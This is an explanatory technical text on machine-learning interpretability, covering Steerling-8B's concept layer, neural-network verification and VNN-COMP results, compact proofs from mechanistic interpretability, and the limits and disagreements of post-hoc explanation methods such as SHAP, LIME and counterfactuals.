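A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network computes a list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer turns $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before the last one, which splits $h$ into three parts:

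$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is a learned direction for a named concept, and its strength $k_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The second sum has the same form but covers about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part that neither sum captures. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones.

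The last layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ for each token $y$, so the token's score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5.0 at some point in a text. This might be the sum of 2.0 from "football", 0.9 from "match reports", 0.3 from other named concepts, 1.4 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other, so subtracting the breakdown for "try" from the breakdown for "goal" shows exactly how much each concept favoured "goal" over "try".

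### What the exact sum guarantees

The contributions are guaranteed to add up to the score for every token and every input, but this guarantee means very little on its own. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over, the sum would be exact for any choice of concepts. Someone could write an equally exact sum using 33,732 random directions in an ordinary language model, and it would explain nothing.

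The breakdown is therefore useful only to the extent that the remainder is small and the labels are right, and Guide Labs trained the model for both. Extra losses push the strengths of the named concepts towards the labels, train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and penalize overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training also drops parts of the remainder at random, so the model learns not to depend on it.

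In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the scores. This figure is based on the sizes of the contributions, regardless of sign. If the named concepts add 3.0 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 2.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the concepts' share is $5.5/6=92\%$, although the remainder is half of the final score of 1.0. The figure also includes unnamed concepts, so the share that a person could read is smaller. Guide Labs could have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

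The proof that bounds an additive model's range also bounds how much the named concepts can add to a token's score. At most 32 of them are active and no strength exceeds 1, so they can add no more than the sum of the 32 largest positive values of $K_i\cdot W_y$. A similar sum bounds the contribution of the unnamed concepts. But the breakdown puts no such limit on the remainder, so it doesn't bound the full score. Even a bound on each token's score wouldn't prevent harmful text, because people can give dangerous instructions in everyday words.

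The same problem affects suppression, one of the concept layer's controls. To suppress a concept, the program pushes $h$ away from the concept's direction and lowers the scores of the tokens that the direction favours. This makes the concept's typical words less likely, but the model can still express the idea in other words.

The concept layer holds about 4% of the weights. Most of the rest are in the layers that compute $h$, which are as opaque as those in any other language model. If "football" gets a strength of 0.8 in a passage about tennis, the breakdown shows the 0.8 but not the reason for it. Madsen and colleagues write, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

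### Whether the labels are right

A label can be wrong because the name does not fit the passages in its cluster, or because the direction that the model learned does not match the name.

Guide Labs used human annotators to test the names. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words unusually common in passages with that concept, and had to name what linked them. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

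| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |

So the automatic names were at least as good as human ones. But the second round covered 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't certify each concept. The study also compared names with words from the labelled passages, so it didn't test the directions inside Steerling-8B.

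For those concepts, Guide Labs listed the tokens whose scores each concept's direction raises most and had a language model rate how well they fitted the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept that matches its name well can still encode other information, which is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

Steering gives more direct evidence, because it changes the computation. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the network's internal numbers and checked whether the text turned to that subject. In an early test on 72 random concepts, text from the steered model scored 1.07 out of 2 for presence of the concept, against 0.03 without steering, which means many directions have roughly the effect their names suggest. However, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong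 the steering. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and the score rose to 1.25. The steered text scored only 1.06 out of 2 for fluency, whereas text produced by asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.59 in the early test.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs tested whether the concept layer hurts performance more as models grow. It trained small models of two types, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. One type generates text from left to right, like most language models, and the other fills in blanks within a block of text, as Steerling-8B does. Madsen and colleagues report that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how fast performance improves with scale.

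The experiments do not show a growing penalty, but they are too imprecise to exclude a modest one. In a model with a backbone of ten million weights, the concept layer makes up about 89% of all the weights, so the smallest models perform unusually badly and the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is. The fitted curves also estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. For the fill-in-the-blank models, this estimate was 1.94 with the layer and 2.66 without it, which would mean the layer eventually helps. But the 90% intervals are wide, from 0.14 to 2.47 with the layer and from 1.95 to 2.84 without it, so the estimates are weak evidence on whether it does.

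Four measures of interpretability, including how well directions matched their names, improved with more computing power. The trend was less smooth within Steerling-8B's training, as the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs then trained the model further with modified losses, which reduced the overlap by 19%.

Steerling-8B's average score on seven standard tests is within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a good result for a model with this constraint. But the models also differ in data and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer on performance. The average also excludes two programming tests, on which Steerling-8B solves only 8.5% and 11.0% of the problems. Guide Labs attributes the model's early weakness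 in programming to a shortage of code in the training data.

### Other readable designs

Steerling-8B makes the last step of a language model readable. Other designs work on different parts of the network. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort them into five families:

| Family | Example | What people can read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
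| Transparent functions | Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, built from curves with one input each | each curve | less expressive, and slower to train |
| Aligned concepts | concept bottleneck models | concept scores | lost information, or the need for labels |
| Separated representations | Backpack models, which give each word several fixed vectors for its senses | the contribution of each sense | separation is hard to enforce without labels |
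| Explicit modules | mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few subnetworks | which subnetworks process an input | complicated routing |
| Sparse pathways | networks trained to switch off most channels | the channels that remain | harder training, and sometimes lower performance |

The survey counts a design as interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. This test is lenient enough that a mixture-of-experts model passes even though each of its subnetworks is opaque. A Backpack model computes its output as a weighted sum of word senses that people can inspect, but the weights are opaque because an ordinary attention network computes them. Steerling-8B also combines readable parts using opaque weights.

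Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the inner layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the usual networks for language, with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in a program with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining network was often small enough to follow from input to output, with neurons that stood for recognisable things such as the type of quotation mark.

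Sparser weights made the networks easier to read but reduced their performance, and larger models improved this trade-off. But the OpenAI team had difficulty keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many. A readable circuit for one task also doesn't explain the rest of the network, so nobody can use it to prove what the model will do on other inputs.

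### Bounding a network's outputs

People can also prove properties of a network without interpreting it. Verification tools use the weights directly to calculate bounds on the output that hold for every input in a region.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons,

$$a=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

and its output is $a+b$. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron lies between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. The proof fails, although the output never actually exceeds 1. The method has lost track of the fact that $a$ and $b$ can't both be positive.

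A better method replaces each neuron's bent function with a straight line that lies above it. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$, so

$$a+b\ \le\ \frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel, and the proof succeeds. Straight lines are easy to add and pass backwards through many layers, and graphics processors can do this for thousands of neurons at once.

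In larger networks, the gap between the lines and the real functions often makes the bound too loose. The tool then picks a neuron and handles two cases separately, one where the neuron is off and outputs zero, and one where it is on and outputs its input. In each case, that neuron needs no approximation. If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits on another neuron. With 50 undecided neurons, there could be $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$, but a good bound can settle large groups of them together. As with ensembles of trees, the worst case is still hard, because a small network can encode a 3-SAT puzzle.

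### What current verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give the results for seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition's website listed the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, won the 2025 competition. In the main part, it settled 2,575 tasks, proving the specification in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The table shows some of the networks in the competition.

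| Network | Weights | Inputs | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | rules about which turn to advise |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | the label survives tiny changes to the pixels |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | the label survives changes to one pixel or more |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
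| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | paraphrases get the same label |

Tools for verifying the collision-avoidance networks have improved considerably. Proofs that originally took from seconds to days, or never finished, now have a time limit of about two minutes each. These networks also have meaningful inputs, such as the state of the aircraft, so specifications can cover large regions of inputs instead of the surroundings of one example.

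The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to what the tools can prove about it. VGGNet-16 is large, but some of its verification tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The specification in a benchmark about indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The vision transformers were made small, and a standard component was replaced, to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of images correctly.

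The verifiers can be wrong. Three of the seven tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a specification on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

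### Why this doesn't reach large language models

Steerling-8B is small for a language model, but it has about 58 times as many weights as VGGNet-16. In a deep network, each layer's approximation errors feed into the next, so the bounds tend to widen. Transformers widen them further because they multiply uncertain quantities together, and linear functions approximate these products poorly.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so a proof about a 100-token reply would have to cover up to $10^{500}$ continuations of each prompt.

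The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid these problems by leaving the language model out of the proof. One of them must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes a 30-number version of that list as input. To write a specification, the designers collect rewordings of one question, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and require the same label everywhere in the box. A proof about the box is valid, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the box may contain sentences with other meanings.

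A faster verifier wouldn't solve this last problem. It also couldn't prove that a model meets a requirement such as "never give harmful advice", because nobody can state that requirement exactly in terms of tokens.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

General verifiers don't use knowledge of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such knowledge makes proofs easier. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

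The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to find the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove that each model gives the right answer for at least a certain share of all possible lists. If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ lists, and a computer can run the model on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. With ten numbers, however, there are more than $10^{18}$ lists, which is too many to check this way.

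A shorter proof can use the algorithm. These models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Suppose the weights show that the largest number gets at least 90% of the attention whenever it exceeds the others by five or more. With full attention, it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any wrong one. The other numbers, with full attention, could put a wrong answer at most 20 points ahead. The right answer then leads by at least

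$$0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7$$

points, so the model is right on every such list. A program can find these limits largely by comparing pairs of numbers, and there are only 4,096 pairs.

If the two largest numbers are close together, the largest might get only 60% of the attention. The guaranteed lead is then $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$, so these lists count as possible mistakes in the proof, even if the model gets them right. This is why short proofs tend to give looser bounds than running every case.

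Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds. This suggests grading an explanation of a network by whether it makes a short proof possible without weakening the bound much.

The main difficulty was noise in the weights. After an explanation has accounted for the main pattern, small deviations remain that follow no rule. Suppose 1,000 of them each move a score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, the total is usually around 0.3. A short proof that doesn't examine each deviation has to allow for all of them moving the score the same way, for a total of 10. These allowances accumulate from one step of the computation to the next, and soon exceed the lead that the proof is meant to establish.

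Later work has reached slightly harder tasks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof method was three times faster than running the network on every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound, although people had found them convincing. A threefold speedup has no practical value for a task this small, but the method exposed gaps in the earlier explanations.

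Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme that could address the noise. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale by averaging over the fine details and working out which of them still matter. They want to group a network's fine features into coarser ones, so that a feature for "scientist" might replace separate features for Einstein and Turing. They also want to bound the effect of whatever the coarse description leaves out.

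The programme poses questions but gives no guarantee for any particular network. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale, but nobody knows which quantity should play that role in a language model. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, such as the length of the context, and say that the methods might yield only "diagnostics", not guarantees. Worst-case guarantees face a further problem, because details that average out on ordinary inputs may not average out when an attacker chooses the input. Image classifiers, for example, can be fooled by invisible changes to an image.

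### The state of full explanation

A full account of a large model's algorithm would help with several of these problems, but none exists. In late 2025, Anthropic still said of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" on the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its interpretability research.

The sparse autoencoder, a popular method, is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can name. Gao and colleagues point out that it reconstructs the activity with some error. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests. Researchers can also change one component of a model and observe the effect. This gives stronger evidence about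 that component, but Gao and colleagues note that such findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

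## Explaining an opaque model with several methods

When nobody can read a model or prove how it will behave, people can still ask narrower questions about individual outputs. Most post-hoc methods take a model and one case, and return either a number for each feature or an altered version of the case. They don't have to imitate the whole model, so part of Rudin's argument about faithfulness doesn't apply to them. But different methods often give different results for the same output, and each result reveals less about the model than it seems to.

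### What each method computes

Take an invented lender's model that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 50. It has two features, each with two values:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 40 |
| High income | 50 | 95 |

Suppose 20% of applicants have a high income and, independently, 80% have low debt. An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 20, and the lender rejects them.

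Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the model again. For example, raising this applicant's income adds 30 points, and lowering their debt adds 20. For an image, the method might cover one patch at a time and record how much the output drops. Berghoff and colleagues point out that these methods can require many runs, that the results depend heavily on the kind of change, and that the altered inputs may not resemble real ones.

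LIME creates many altered versions of the case, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Versions closer to the original get more weight in the fit. With equal weights on all four cells of the table, the linear model assigns 42.5 points to high income and 32.5 to low debt. If the cell where both features change gets almost no weight, the figures approach 30 and 20. The explanation therefore depends partly on the weights the user chooses.

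SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Let $v(S)$ be the average score when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. Here $v$ is 46 with neither feature fixed, 36 with income fixed, 26 with debt fixed and 20 with both. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it is fixed first and its effect when it is fixed second:

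$$\Phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\big[(36-46)+(20-26)\big]=-8$$

$$\Phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12\big[(26-46)+(20-36)\big]=-18$$

The two values add up to −26, the difference between 20 and 46. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be fixed. The number of orders grows very quickly, so programs usually estimate the values or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

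SHAP also has more than one version. One lets the remaining features vary freely, which can create combinations that no real person has. Another lets them vary only as they do among people who share the fixed values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these two ways of computing $v$ agree only when the features are independent.

A counterfactual explanation is an altered case, ideally the closest one, that gets a different decision. For this applicant it is "with a high income, you would have been approved". Low debt alone would bring the score only to 40, so an applicant who concluded from the SHAP values that debt was the main problem and paid it off would be rejected again. SHAP gives debt the larger value because high debt is unusual among applicants, while low income is normal.

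For neural networks, a program can calculate the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Slopes can mislead where the output has levelled off. If $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ and $x=3$, the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without this input. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes on a straight path from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

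$$(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the result is $3\times\frac13=1$. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the slopes over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. If a neuron has a relevance of 8, and two neurons in the previous layer contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they receive 6 and 2. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap. The method is fast, but it requires access to the network's internal structure, which a customer or an outside examiner may not have.

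All these methods explain one output at a time. To find patterns across outputs, a program can compute heatmaps for thousands of images and group similar heatmaps.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | How does the output change if this part of the input changes? |
| LIME | Which simple model behaves most like this one near the case? |
| SHAP | How does each feature help to move the output away from the average? |
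| Gradient | How strongly does the output respond to a tiny change? |
| Relevance propagation | Which inputs did the score come from, layer by layer? |
| Counterfactual | What would have led to another decision? |
| Clustering | Does the model use the same kind of evidence in many cases? |

The lender's applicant probably wants the counterfactual, while an analyst asking why the score is unusually low wants SHAP. The best argument for using several methods is that no single number per feature can answer all of these questions.

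### The "portable" label on X-rays

Explanations have exposed serious faults that accuracy tests missed. Berghoff and colleagues mention image classifiers that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. One recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, and another recognised pneumonia by the word "portable" on the X-ray.

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the label and pneumonia often occur together. A test on held-out images from the same hospitals would not reveal the network's reliance on the label, because the label predicts pneumonia equally well in those images. The network would fail in a hospital that prints no label, or one that uses portable machines for every patient.

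Such a fault is easier to establish with several methods. Suppose that a heatmap for one X-ray highlights the corner with the label. This could be a coincidence, so to see how common the pattern is, the developers compute heatmaps for 2,000 X-rays and group them, and 300 highlight the same corner. To test whether the label itself affects the output, they cover it on those 300 images, and the average predicted probability of pneumonia drops from 85% to 40%. When they add the label to X-rays of healthy patients, the probability rises.

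The developers could remove the labels and retrain the network, but they would have to check it again afterwards, because images from portable machines may also differ in contrast or in the patient's posture. A heatmap can show a word in a corner much more clearly than a slight difference in contrast across the whole image. Berghoff and colleagues add that these methods aren't designed to show which combinations of image regions led to a decision. Heatmaps with nothing suspicious in them therefore don't prove that the network uses sound evidence.

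### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first systematically measured disagreement between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The data scientists cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They did not expect different methods to give a feature the same score.

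Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods looked more consistent when the comparison ignored order and counted only the features shared among the top five. But any two lists of five from seven features must share at least three, so this overlap is weak evidence that the methods agree.

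The methods disagreed more on text, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP, which both ranked large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

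Such figures don't show that any of the methods is wrong. In the lender's example, SHAP puts debt first and perturbation puts income first, and both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is right usually makes no sense until someone specifies what a missing feature means and what the case is compared with. Disagreement is more worrying if it remains when those choices are the same for each method.

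Later studies found that the same method can also give different explanations for different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models whose predictions agreed and found that 35.4% had substantially different explanations, with rank correlations below 0.5. The share ranged from under 20% on a banknote dataset with four features to over 60% on a text dataset with 856. Explanations can differ even between networks of the same design. In *Signal or noise?*, heatmaps from networks trained on electrocardiograms with different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52.

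Each of these explanations may be faithful to its own model, but the explanation may depend on which of many equally good models the training happened to produce. This is a problem for people who hope to learn about the heart or about borrowers.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this is unavoidable. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. Some good models will rely mostly on income, and other equally good models on the ratio. A ranking of the two features must then change from model to model, declare a tie, or be wrong about some of the models. The three researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

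### What averaging improves

When explanation methods disagree, one option is to average their results. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) scale each heatmap so that its values add up to one, then average the heatmaps pixel by pixel. In a second version, they divide the average by the spread between the methods, which gives less weight to pixels where the methods disagree.

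They prove that the average has a smaller squared error than the typical method. If $E_j$ is the heatmap from method $j$, $\bar E$ the average of all $J$ heatmaps and $\hat E$ the true explanation, then

$$\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2=\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2-\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2$$

The last term measures disagreement, so averaging helps more when the methods differ more. Suppose the true relevance of a pixel is 0.5 and two methods give 0.3 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, but the average, 0.45, has a squared error of only 0.0025 because the methods err in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel. If the methods instead give 0.7 and 0.9, both are too high, and averaging can't remove the error they share. The average, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.09, which is slightly better than the mean of the two methods' squared errors, 0.10, but much worse than the first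 method's 0.04.

Rieger and Hansen tested the idea by dividing photographs into segments and removing them in order from most to least relevant, according to each heatmap. A heatmap scores well if the network's output falls quickly as segments are removed. The table compares the averages with the best single method for each of five networks.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Average adjusted for disagreement |
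|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and the best single method varied between networks, so averaging is a sensible choice for a user who can't test them all. The experiment shows that averages are better at finding the parts of a picture that affect the output, but not that they are easier for people to understand or that they reveal why those parts matter.

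The proof also assumes that a true explanation exists and that every method estimates it. This assumption fails when the methods measure different things. For the lender's applicant, perturbation attributes 60% of the total effect to income, and SHAP attributes 31%. The applicant can't learn from the average, about 45%, what to change or why the score is unusual.

Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models instead of averaging over methods. This reduced the share of reversed rankings to below 1%, but features that could replace each other ended up tied. A tie is the right answer for a scientist studying which measurements carry information, but it is less useful to a loan applicant, because the lender used one particular model and the average describes all the retrained ones.

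### Why agreement is weak evidence

Explanation methods are often not independent, which makes their agreement less convincing. The version of SHAP that Krishna and colleagues tested fits a weighted linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, and this probably explains part of the two methods' agreement on photographs. Sarpong and Commey list closer relationships between methods. In some simple networks, for example, one form of relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so the second method adds no evidence when both highlight the same pixels.

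Methods can also share a blind spot. Suppose a laboratory instrument drifts during the day, so a blood marker reads as the true level plus the drift. A blank sample measures the drift alone. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first:

$$\text{disease score}=\text{marker}-\text{blank}$$

The blank contains no information about the patient, but the model needs it to correct the marker. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and counterfactuals all give suppressors some importance. The methods correctly show that the model uses the blank, but a doctor would be wrong to take their agreement as evidence that the blank reveals something about the disease. Adding another method of the same kind wouldn't help the doctor tell the difference.

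*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Agreement on a model trained this way is partly a result of the training objective, so it can't independently confirm the explanations.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence when the methods calculate importance differently. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* ranks the features of a dementia model by how often they had to change to produce a different diagnosis. Most of the top features had also ranked high in an earlier analysis. This makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of one formula, but it doesn't rule out suppressors or a fault in the data, since every method uses the same model and the same patients.

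### A theorem about guessing

There are some questions that no method in a certain class can answer, even if many of those methods agree. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its values for a sum of models are the sums of its values for each model, so one can explain each term of an additive model separately. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and integrated gradients have them.

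Suppose two additive models have income curves that both average 0.2 and both equal 0.5 at an applicant's income. SHAP gives income a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 in both models. But just above the applicant's income, the first curve rises and the second falls, so the applicant can't tell from this value whether earning slightly more would help.

Suppose someone uses only the SHAP values to decide whether the curve rises. Since the values are the same for both models, any rule based on them must give the answer "rises" with the same probability $q$ for each. The answer is right with probability $q$ for the first model and $1-q$ for the second. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the SHAP values and tossed a weighted coin.

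Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general for models with many features. The result requires a family of models flexible enough to behave either way near the case and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. If income has a constant weight and the applicant earns more than average, a positive SHAP value does prove that the weight is positive. The result also requires the baseline to include cases away from the applicant, where the model can compensate.

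The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still do better than a coin toss on some real networks. The theorem also covers only methods that have all of the properties. A plain gradient, for example, isn't complete. It gives the slope at the applicant's income directly, but only at that exact point.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a slightly higher income helps, one can raise it in small steps and see how the scores change. In their running example, an irrelevant watermark on X-rays, one can compare the outputs with and without the watermark. Somebody has to suspect the watermark before running this test, and heatmaps are a good way to find features to suspect.

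Attribution that gives each feature one number can fail even for a very simple function. Suppose an applicant scores 100 if two documents are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either document lowers the score by 100, and so does removing both. The documents' values would each have to be 100 and also add up to 100, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such attribution fails for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that giving values to groups of features can solve the problem. In this example, the pair of documents would get a single value of 100.

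### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* what the recipient of an explanation can conclude with certainty. The recipient starts with a family of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one case rules out every tree that gives a different output for that case, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the remaining trees can produce fewer combinations of predictions than before.

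One of the methods is the anchor, a rule such as "income below 30 and debt above 10" together with its precision, which is the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions in general | functions whose slope changes no faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
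| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The negative results all arise because a sufficiently flexible model can change its behaviour in a tiny region to produce any required explanation, while keeping its predictions on all the other cases that the recipient will ever check. Günther and colleagues prove that these results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors don't overlap.

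The two explanations that are informative even for very complex models are themselves guarantees. An anchor with 100% precision gives the decision for virtually every case in a box, much like the sufficient reasons that Kumar computed for the earthquake ensemble. The closest counterfactual, which Chen and colleagues' method computes for trees, guarantees that no smaller change alters the decision. Most counterfactual software stops once it finds a reasonably close case, so its results lack this guarantee.

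The definition counts only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. An explanation may also make some conclusions much more likely, but Günther and colleagues leave that to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

However, an explanation can count as informative while revealing almost nothing. A forest of 100 trees of depth 10 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 1,000, so SHAP counts as informative about it. But the proof relies on a sample of about $2^{1000}$ cases, far more than anyone could collect. A limit on a model's complexity makes an explanation useful only if the limit is tight, and a model that simple may be readable without an explanation.

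### When the provider has an interest in the result

So far, everyone involved has wanted an accurate explanation, as developers do when they look for a bug. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers people who don't share a goal, such as a bank and a customer it has rejected. If the bank has to explain its decision, perhaps by law, it has a reason to prefer an explanation that the customer can't use against it.

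The bank can choose among many explanations without lying, because it picks the model, the explanation method, the settings and the people SHAP compares the applicant with. In a standard dataset on German credit, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a bank could mention income and leave out the postcode. They also trained a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions. Even when the two models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could differ.

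Customers can't tell a good explanation from a convenient one by looking at it. In another of the experiments, the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. People can also alter explanations without changing a model's predictions.

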